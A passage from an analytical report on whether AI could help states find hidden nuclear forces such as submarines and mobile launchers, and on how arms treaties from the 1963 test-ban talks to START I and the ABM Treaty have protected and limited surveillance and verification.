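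AI can raise G by separating a submarine's sound from that of ships, waves and animals, and it may lower D by recognising fainter patterns. If AI gains 6 decibels in total and sound spreads evenly in all directions, the detection range doubles and each sensor covers four times the area. But making the next class of submarines 6 decibels quieter would cancel this gain. Background noise also makes detection harder, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that commercial shipping is making the oceans louder while submarines are getting quieter.

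A weak signal also limits what any software can extract. Listening for longer and averaging out the noise can help find a faint sound, but with simple averaging a gain of 6 decibels takes about 16 times as much listening. During that time the submarine moves and the water conditions change. AI can make better use of each recording, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the hydrophone in a usable form. Pimpale, who is generally optimistic about AI, expects machine learning to extend the range of sonar but doubts that better sonar alone would end the submarine's advantage.

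There is little public information about real programmes. SIPRI's 2024 paper, citing a January 2024 press report, describes Australia, Britain and the United States as "investigating" how AI could speed up the processing of sonar data to track Chinese submarines. That is evidence of research, but it falls well short of a trial with published results. The same paper reports that in 2024 the US Navy and a Pentagon innovation office announced a system for detecting underwater threats, which they had built in a year by adding commercial machine learning to existing uncrewed vehicles. The speed is impressive, but "underwater threats" can include mines, which, unlike submarines, do not move or have to run quietly.

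The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026) reports that Australia plans to spend 63 to 76 billion Australian dollars on underwater warfare over a decade, much of it on nuclear-powered submarines. It plans to spend another 550 to 650 million on underwater ranges and other facilities where the navy can test sensors and automated systems. The ranges may matter more for AI than their share of the budget suggests, because they can supply recordings in which engineers know exactly where the submarine was.

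Active sonar can detect even a silent submarine by sending out a pulse of sound and picking up the echo, but the pulse also reveals the searching ship's position. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at 50 to 100 km, though navies keep the exact figures secret. At that range, one ship could cover between about 7,900 and 31,400 square km. To watch ten million square miles of open ocean all at once, a navy would need roughly 800 to 3,300 ships, even if their areas of coverage fitted together perfectly. A sea of 400,000 square km, about the size of the Yellow Sea, would take between 13 and 51 ships. Submarines that stay in a small sea are therefore much easier to search for, but the searching ships would have to operate within range of the weapons of the country that owns the submarines.

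### Other traces of a submarine

Submarines also leave traces that are not sounds. Pimpale reviews several ways to detect them:

| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensors | Disturbance of the local magnetic field by the hull | Short range |
| Heat and turbulence sensors | Water warmed by the reactor or stirred by the propeller | Faint when the submarine is deep and slow |
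| Satellite radar | The submarine's wake at the surface | Faint when the submarine is deep and slow; cannot look under ice |
| Satellite lidar (laser ranging) | Light reflected from the hull | Depth of about 200 m; cloud and ice block it |
| Neutrino detectors | Particles from the reactor | Present detectors are far too large or insensitive |

Physics limits the benefit of more sensitive magnetic detectors. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Conventional detectors work at a few hundred metres. Pimpale credits a superconducting detector that China developed in 2017 with a range of 6 km, which is about what the cube law predicts for a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity. A detector with that range could help a navy that already knew roughly where to look, but it could not search an ocean.

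The satellite methods are more worrying for submarine navies because they could search without a starting point. Lidar needs a cloudless sky, and Pimpale notes that an attacker could wait for a clear day. But to find every submarine, the attacker would need clear skies over all the patrol areas at once, and the submarines would have to stay in shallow water. Neutrino detection is the most speculative idea on the list. No shielding can stop the neutrinos that a reactor emits, but they pass through detectors almost as easily as through anything else, and one existing detector holds 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make detectors much smaller but concedes that this may not be physically possible.

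Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry sensors into places too dangerous for a crewed submarine, or follow an SSBN from port. AI would help most with steering and decisions, because the vehicles would often be out of contact with their operators. It would help less with power. Diesel engines are noisy, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most uncrewed underwater vehicles have low endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. A small vehicle's sensors also sit close to its noisy motor. An SSBN that suspected it was being followed could lead the vehicle past friendly ships or hydrophones, a manoeuvre the Soviet navy called "delousing".

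Combining detection methods could achieve more than any one of them. In the most plausible case for AI that Winter-Levy described, a network merges sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar and intercepted messages and finds patterns that people would miss. Two weak clues from unrelated sensors can add up to a strong one. But the sensors have to be in the right place, and some would have to sit in waters where the other side could remove them or feed them false signals, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

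### Is concealment failing?

Loss summarises Lieber and Press's case as two trends that reinforce each other: accurate weapons defeat hardening, and better sensors defeat concealment. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise described a growing ability, in the United States and elsewhere, to attack mobile nuclear forces. In correspondence published in 2018, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argued that Lieber and Press had been too confident about what an attacker could know. Edward Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI can also help the side that is hiding. It can design deceptions as well as look for them, and may leave both sides less sure of what they are seeing.

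Pimpale accepts that no state today could find all of another's submarines, but argues that in the 2030s a state might expose its rival's submarines for a time if it gained a long lead in AI and could use it to design and build sensors cheaply. This forecast is qualitative and isn't based on a model of a search. It may prove too cautious about AI progress. Pimpale expects AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, and the best models of late 2026 already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But satellites and underwater vehicles still have to be manufactured, and Pimpale regards mass production as the biggest uncertainty.

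Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that short periods of exposure are possible, as the Cold War showed. They doubt one would be enough, because the attacker has to find everything at once while its rivals work on countermeasures. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick that works through likely moves and countermoves and concludes that SSBNs should remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Pimpale cites the same study and concedes that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but objects that the conclusion may not hold if one side is several years ahead.

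Much therefore depends on which side can adapt faster, and the answer may differ between land and sea. A launcher's owner can put up mesh and build decoys in months. Pimpale estimates that a new class of submarine would take five to seven years, even with very advanced AI doing most of the design, whereas new sensors might take two to four. A breakthrough in detection is less likely at sea than on land, but it would be harder to recover from, because the fleet could be exposed for years. Captains could still go deeper, slow down or use decoys straight away, which would help against some sensors more than others.

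In a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer judge that key parts of the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states are likely to survive in the near term, while smaller forces may become more vulnerable. They name India, Pakistan and North Korea as states with smaller and less varied forces. Their judgement about advanced states relies on a 2025 article by Charles Glaser and is an expert assessment, not a test result.

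Lalwani asked what a US president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have reason to doubt the claim. A country can practise on its own trucks and submarines, but that would not answer Loss's objection that only real use can validate such a system.

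## What makes an arms limit verifiable

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. A state has to observe what the other side is doing, judge whether that breaks the agreement, and decide how to respond if it does. It can observe with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. It can also use cooperative measures, which are steps the inspected state takes to help, such as displays, notifications and inspections. Better sensors help mainly with observing, because even a detailed satellite photograph of a new building may not settle whether the treaty forbids it.

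Judging violations and responding to them have caused at least as much trouble. Ifft's working paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, distinguishes minor violations, such as mistakes by field commanders, from breaches that defeat an agreement's purpose. Ifft thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

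No monitoring system can catch every violation, so negotiators need a standard for how much is enough. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States in the 1980s, called verification "effective" if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes this definition, which amounts to a condition on timing:

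d + r ≤ b,

where d is the time needed to detect the violation, r is the time needed to respond, and b is the time before the violation pays off.

Suppose a state secretly starts building a surveillance system that will expose its rival's forces in three years. If the rival can hide its mobile launchers under mesh within six months, it can discover the project up to two and a half years after it starts and still respond in time. If its only remedy is a new class of submarine, even discovery on the first day would be too late, based on Pimpale's estimate of the building time. The hardest case is breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a militarily significant violation. A state that already had satellites and software for tracking tanks might need very little time to start tracking launchers with them.

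Each term in this standard leaves room for argument. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, Allan Krass noted that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with SALT, the US-Soviet agreements limiting strategic arms, while the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. Reagan's officials also preferred the word "effective" to the older "adequate". Their supporters thought the older standard had excused too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25, a new intercontinental missile, as an example.

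### Three inspections or seven

The clearest example of such an argument comes from the nuclear test ban talks between 1958 and 1963. Seismometers detect both underground explosions and earthquakes, and at the time scientists could not always tell the two apart. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified events (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). By April 1963 the two sides were much closer. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West now asked for seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

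The drop from 20 was partly due to improvements in seismology, which left fewer tremors unexplained. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), a note by CIA director John McCone, records a forecast made that February by William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and thought that intelligence might rule out as many as half. A simple calculation shows what three or seven visits could then have achieved, assuming that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a nuclear test when they visit one. It uses a series of six tests, the low end of what a new fusion weapon would have required, according to the same note.

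| Unidentified events a year | Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 12% | 58% |
| 25 | 7 | 28% | 90% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% | 32% |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 62% |

Real inspectors would have raised these chances by going to the most suspicious sites first. But they might have missed the evidence there, and the smallest tests would not have registered. Foster put the detection limit at one kiloton in granite and 10 to 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock.

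Neither three inspections nor seven would have been enough if one secret test could have changed the military balance. If only a series of tests mattered, seven looked fairly good and three might have deterred a cautious government. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could hide one test, or perhaps a few, but not a meaningful series. Defence secretary Robert McNamara said at a White House meeting that six inspections, or eight to ten, would probably rule out a significant test, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). McCone argued in a written dissent that the Soviet Union could spread a series over several locations without being caught and would learn something useful from it.

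The official American position that month was ten inspections, but Foster would have settled for six, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider five. These officials had the same seismic data. McNamara also considered the risk of a world in which every country could test freely, and judged it greater than the risk of Soviet cheating.

Gallagher, a political scientist, traced such disputes through the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton in *The Politics of Verification*. The book is one of three works on which Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, bases an argument about verifying limits on AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). In Daley's summary of Gallagher's history, instruments have real detection limits and evasion has real costs, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. One of Daley's examples is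 muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, and supporters stressed how hard the scheme would be to carry out.

The talks on a full test ban failed. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying, and in July 1963 he withdrew even the offer of two or three. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Khrushchev did worry about spying. In a July 1962 cable quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate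 his missiles" and probably cared even more about concealing Soviet weakness. Khrushchev later wrote much the same in his memoirs.

### How proof of compliance can expose a weakness

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory around this kind of fear. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both prefer an agreement that leaves them in the same position without the expense, yet they rarely sign one. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. The theory therefore also has to explain why states don't allow such inspections.

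In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches for signs of it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ within a given period. Monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ. An agreement creates a surplus S, the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use it to reward compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from success, compared with what it would get if caught and punished. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

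[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Coe and Vaynman assume that successful arming becomes known at once, so the cheater loses the reward if the arming succeeds, or if it fails but is detected.

With arbitrary values of 20 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, monitoring has to catch at least 33 per cent of cheating attempts if cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, monitoring has to catch about 88 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A weapon that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

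If the monitoring state can meet the requirement with its own satellites and spies, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise the inspected state has to admit inspectors, who may learn more than whether it is complying. For example, a visit to a base can reveal how to attack it. Past some level of access, the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that access not go past this level, because the inspected state can foresee the danger and will refuse.

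An open deal, one with inspections, is possible only if the minimum access needed to deter cheating is below the maximum the inspected state can safely allow. Suppose that state can safely allow enough access for a 50 per cent chance of detection. A treaty could then limit the slower weapon in the example, which needs a 33 per cent chance, but not the faster one. When access carries no military risk, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can open up until cheating is no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

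They argue that this trade-off is severe often enough to explain a large share of arms control failures. The arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch, but could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could switch to making warplanes, so France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted, partly because inspections would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

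Iraq is their starkest case. After the Gulf War of 1991, it had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. To prove that the programmes were over, Iraq would have had to open that office and Saddam's palaces to inspection while the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow the regime. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

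The assumption that successful arming becomes known fits surveillance badly. A state with a new missile may want its rival to know, because the missile gives it bargaining power, but a state that has learned to find its rival's launchers would rather keep quiet to avoid prompting countermeasures. A cheater could then succeed without losing the rewards of the agreement, so monitoring would have to catch more attempts while they were under way. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never produces a false accusation, though they allow for a few. They acknowledge that a deal gets harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state may be punished even when it complies.

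### Silos, biotechnology and image analysis

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed measuring this on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector might learn. They applied both scales to 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and compared the results with attempts to limit those technologies.

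Long-range missiles can be told apart from civilian rockets, and because they have few uses, inspecting them would reveal little about anything else. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its missiles and its space programme. Later it put missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept flying from well-known sites, so American analysts could distinguish the two from above. What states can observe also affects what they choose to limit. The Congressional Research Service (1982) says the first SALT agreement limited launchers instead of warheads partly because of the limits of monitoring. Mobile missiles are harder to monitor than fixed ones. A Cold War study group thought US intelligence could probably check Soviet declarations of fixed missile sites but was weak on mobile launchers (U.S. State Department, *Report of the Inspection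 Study Group*).

Biotechnology does badly on both. Daley's example is a fermenter that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons and sits in a plant full of commercial secrets. States have banned biological weapons by treaty but have never agreed on a standing system to verify the ban. Daley adds that ordinary disputes over trade secrets, defence research and export controls also helped to defeat the attempt to create one.

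| Technology | Can an observer tell the banned use from the permitted one? | How widely is it used? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes; they look unlike space-launch sites | Narrowly |
| Biotechnology | Rarely; the same equipment serves both | Widely |
| AI-assisted image analysis | Rarely; the same software can look for tanks, lorries or launchers | Widely |

The last row applies their scales to a case they did not classify, because their survey covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not supporting technologies. They expect AI in general to become one of the hardest technologies to limit, because its military uses will be hard to tell from civilian ones and states will fear what inspectors could learn from its inner workings. Image analysis seems to be a clear example. An agency that had to prove its software could not recognise missile launchers would have to show what the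 software could recognise, and a rival could use that knowledge to hide its forces.

Even if the software scores poorly, some of what a state does with it may score better. Vaynman and Volpe, like Su and colleagues, favour limits on behaviour for such technologies. Vaynman and Volpe's reason is that other states can see at least some of the behaviour's effects. But a state learns of a violation only after it has happened. It still has time to protest if a patrol has come too close to a submarine base, but there may be no time if the violation is the final search before a disarming strike.

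### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

AI could also help verify agreements. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to improve the prospects for arms control, because a state that can see enough from outside does not need to ask for access. Daley accepts that this can happen but argues that the software that finds evidence of cheating can also extract secrets from the data a state hands over to prove its compliance.

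Daley considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. Even a bare series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with power consumption, satellite images and hiring records, it might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing capacity. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again a few years later with better software. A government that expects this will share less, and its rival will be less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying that led the first government to hold back.

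In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, AI raises the chance of detecting cheating from a given set of data, but may lower the amount of data that a state can safely release. In the earlier example, the agreement needed a 33 per cent chance of detection and the inspected state could tolerate 50 per cent. If better analysis made each record so revealing that the state could safely allow only 30 per cent, the agreement would become impossible even though the monitoring technology had improved. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on what needs checking. Better analysis of a state's own satellite images can reveal a new missile silo without the other side's help. Satellite images can't show what a rival's analysts are looking for, so a limit on image analysis would depend much more on data that the inspected state agreed to provide.

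Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to pass on evidence of compliance and as little else as possible. The inspected state would also be able to check what the inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. The 1987 treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor at a factory exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. That sensor had to distinguish between a few types of large object. Daley says recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement. Filtering also could not stop a rival from combining the filtered result with intelligence from elsewhere.

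Coe and Vaynman also suggest filtering information through a third party that inspects and reports only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. Iraq's experience with the penetrated inspection teams shows that the second condition may not be met.

### What would count against the theory

Coe and Vaynman predict that states will reach an agreement when, and only when, they can verify it safely. Agreements that last without adequate verification would count against this prediction, as would failures to agree when verification was available at an acceptable risk.

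The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a partial example of the first. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), it held for nearly three years while the two sides were still arguing about how to verify a treaty. But it was temporary, and either side could end it by announcing new tests, as Moscow did in 1961. The moratorium suggests that states will accept weak verification for a while when the commitment is easy to leave, but it does not show that they would do so in a permanent treaty.

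New START fits the theory less well. The United States and Russia had already accepted its inspections, and much of what it limited was visible from space, yet it lapsed with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to extending it. Neither obstacle is mainly about inspectors seeing too much. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that analysts should ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate before considering how to enforce an agreement.

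States may also want something other than savings from arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage, often in the same negotiation. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only energetic testing could keep the United States superior in every area of nuclear weapons technology, an objection that inspections could not have answered. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later US-Soviet talks, concludes that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic monitoring, and that the main obstacle was the reluctance of several US administrations to restrict testing further.

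Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. They add that domestic opponents have influence only because the trade-off prevents inspections strict enough to satisfy them. This second reply makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any complaint about verification could count as evidence for the trade-off. Krass warned that such complaints often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable.

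Measuring the trade-off is a related problem. Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials believed about it at the time. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, both sides judged the danger of inspections to be severe in the early 1980s and mild a few years later. New inspection procedures account for some of the change, but the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were exaggerating the danger. Leaders who want an agreement may persuade themselves that inspections are safe. A fairer test would rate the danger before anyone knew how the talks would end. Vaynman and Volpe's scales help because they are based on the technology, though Vaynman and Volpe applied them to cases whose outcomes were already known.

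The two theories also explain one of the main successes differently. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and SALT succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets. Both changes happened in the same few years, so this case cannot show which mattered more. The difference is important for limits on surveillance because better sensors would help little if banned and permitted uses of the software still looked the same.

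A working filter would test more directly whether fear of exposure is the main obstacle. If engineers could show that a check on image analysis revealed compliance and almost nothing else, and rivals still refused it, the main obstacle would have to be something else. Perry World House mentions another possibility, that states want to keep their options open while a technology is new, which a filter would not change.

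## How earlier treaties protected, used and limited surveillance

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly protected surveillance. Satellites let each side count the other's missiles without on-site inspections, and until the late 1980s neither side accepted much verification beyond that. Limiting the surveillance of nuclear forces would therefore depart from long practice. But the treaties do contain some useful precedents, including a rule on where one kind of sensor could be placed and which way it could face.

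### The clauses of 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze most launchers for such missiles for five years. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement contain the same three promises in almost the same words. Each side would check compliance with its national technical means, in a manner consistent with international law. Each also promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means.

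Later treaties repeated the promise not to interfere. A US government commentary on one of them, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that a party may not destroy, blind or jam the other side's monitoring systems. These systems include satellites, ships and aircraft used to observe missile tests, and ground stations such as an American radar in Alaska. The promise covers only monitoring that complies with international law, so it would not protect an aircraft that entered the other side's airspace.

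The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could presumably continue to do so. This concerned the US delegation, which stated for the record six days before the signing that it attached importance to the concealment clause where navies fit out and berth submarines.

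Both clauses protect monitoring according to its purpose, but one photograph can serve several purposes. A picture that shows how many silos a missile field contains also shows where they are. This added little to the Soviet Union's risk in 1972, because its land-based missiles stood in fixed launchers whose positions American intelligence would have recorded with or without a treaty. A government also could not have jammed the collection of targeting information without disrupting the count, since the same camera did both.

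The United States wanted the *Interim Agreement* to ban mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles because they would be difficult to count. The Soviet Union refused, and the agreement did not cover them. The American delegation withdrew its proposal on 20 May but declared that it would regard any deployment of such launchers as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Eleven days earlier, it had called for future talks to reduce "threats to the survivability of our respective strategic retaliatory forces". The delegation was therefore opposing one of the main ways to protect the forces it wanted to survive an attack.

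### Counting mobile launchers without following them

The Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles in the 1980s anyway, some on roads and some on railways. START I, the treaty that the two countries signed on 31 July 1991, had to count them without making them easy to destroy. Its text, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, sets these rules for launchers that travel by road:

| Place or activity | Rule |
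|---|---|
| Restricted area, where launchers are based | At most 5 square km and ten launchers |
| Deployment area, where they train | At most 125,000 square km, with one missile base |
| Relocation to another site | At most 25 days; no more than 15 per cent of launchers away at once, or five if that is more |
| Exercise dispersal | At most 30 days; no more than two in any two calendar years |
| Open display on request | At most 10 per cent of launchers per request |
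| Operational dispersal in a crisis | No limit on number, length or size |

In the simplified case used earlier, in which one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, one warhead could destroy all ten launchers in a compact restricted area. Covering a deployment area of the largest permitted size, which is slightly bigger than North Korea, would take at least 4,400 such warheads. START I allowed each side 4,900 warheads on all its ballistic missiles combined. An attacker who watched only the roads would need fewer, but still a great many to destroy the launchers of a single base.

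Once a launcher left its base, its owner had to disclose very little. According to the US commentary, the owner gave no notice of routine movements within a deployment area. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required the owner to report an exercise dispersal no later than 18 hours after it began. A launcher driving at 40 km/h needs about five hours to go from the centre of a circular deployment area to its edge, so it could have been almost anywhere in the area by the time the report was due.

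Relocations required more openness. The owner announced the origin, destination and departure date at least 24 hours ahead, which gave a rival some idea of where to look. But the owner could wait until up to 48 hours after the launcher arrived to report its positions along the route, and had to include only one position every four days. These positions could help a rival check the owner's account of the journey, but they were far too old to use for targeting.

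Each side could request up to seven displays a year, including those of rail launchers and bombers, with no more than two at the same missile base. After a request for road launchers, the owner had 12 hours to open the roofs of the garages in the chosen restricted areas and move the launchers at least halfway out. The launchers had to stay in view until 18 hours after the request, which gave the other side's satellites at least six hours to photograph them. Photographs showing more launchers than the owner had declared would be evidence of cheating, but a lower count would prove nothing, because some launchers might be out training.

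The treaty also relaxed the old ban on concealment. It forbade concealment that would impede verification, but exempted the usual cover and camouflage at missile bases and in deployment areas. Crews could hide their launchers in the forest as long as they displayed them when the other side asked.

A state could still have built extra launchers and never brought them to a declared base. START I addressed this mainly by letting each side station permanent monitors at factories that made missiles for mobile launchers. The monitors could count each missile as it left the factory without knowing where it went afterwards. Each of these missiles also carried its own serial number. Inspectors could visit a base after an exercise to check that the launchers there, together with those still away, did not exceed the declared total.

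Because the negotiators took the danger of exposure seriously, they allowed a state that feared for the survival of its forces in a crisis to declare an operational dispersal. It could then send out all its launchers, submarines and bombers, and suspend inspections, displays and nearly all notifications for as long as it wanted. According to the US commentary, the two sides chose to suspend these provisions because they could endanger survivability or give the other side militarily significant information. Monitoring at the factories continued, since it revealed nothing about where the launchers were. Afterwards the state had to provide the notifications it had withheld, and its rival could request two extra displays.

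START I limited what a state had to reveal about its launchers, but not how hard a rival could search for them. The protection it gave launchers depended on the gaps between satellite passes. Lieber and Press's satellite model covers North Korea, which is almost as large as one deployment area. If a real constellation could both photograph roads and recognise launchers, the same treaty rules would protect launchers much less than in 1991.

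### A limit on where radars could stand

The ABM Treaty restricted one type of sensor, the large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. Missile defences of the time relied on these radars. A state needed them to direct interceptors across its whole territory, and they took longer to build than the interceptors. If one side built a network of them inland, it might later add interceptors quickly and break out of the treaty.

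The treaty therefore confined radars for missile defence to small areas. Around its capital, for example, each side could place them in no more than six circular sites, each up to 3 km across. Article VI required each side to place new early-warning radars "along the periphery of its national territory" and face them outward. A radar on the border can detect approaching missiles early, but one further inland that looks across the country is better placed to follow warheads towards their targets. The rule let each side keep early warning of an attack while making a nationwide defence harder to prepare.

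A further agreed statement, printed with the *Interim Agreement*, limited the power of other phased-array radars. The product of a radar's average emitted power in watts and its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million, so a radar with a 300-square-metre antenna could emit at most 10,000 watts on average. The limit did not apply to radars that tracked objects in space or served as national technical means. These exceptions depended on a radar's purpose, which is harder to observe than its location.

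### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the 1970s the Soviet Union needed a radar to watch for missiles approaching from the northeast. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, describes how the site was chosen in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and nothing to support construction. Building inland near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, would be easier and cheaper. Defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision towards Krasnoyarsk. Officially, the Soviets would say that the radar tracked objects in space, a claim Krepon considers not entirely false.

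Construction of the station began around 1979. American satellites discovered it in 1983, when work was well under way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. The newspaper's *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that the station was about 750 km from the nearest border and looked out over some 4,000 km of Soviet territory, including fields of intercontinental missiles. American officials thought this made it suitable for directing a missile defence. They complained in 1983 and demanded that the Soviet Union take the station down.

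Moscow in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty by replacing old warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with phased arrays, since neither site was on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that the treaty permitted modernisation. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up its plans for the two radars, but Washington refused, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*.

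At least one Soviet official had already accepted the main American point. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a December 1986 note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced into the country. Katayev (1986) also recorded that the Americans disputed Moscow's numerous explanations about monitoring space.

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress and their staff tour the Krasnoyarsk radar station for almost four hours. Zimmerman's *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the visit was meant to help solve at least one serious arms control problem. Construction stopped the following month. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control expert still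 described it as a space-tracking station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

American diplomats looked for a way to make it easier for the Soviet Union to back down. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a U.S. State Department memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, included an option for the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar and perhaps build a space facility on the site. In a statement of 31 August 1988, the United States still insisted that the radar be dismantled (Federation of American Scientists, 1988).

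Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and the radar was an obstacle. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning, that the military had chosen the site for convenience and cost, and that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". Demolition had begun by the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

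### Why the site settled more than the purpose

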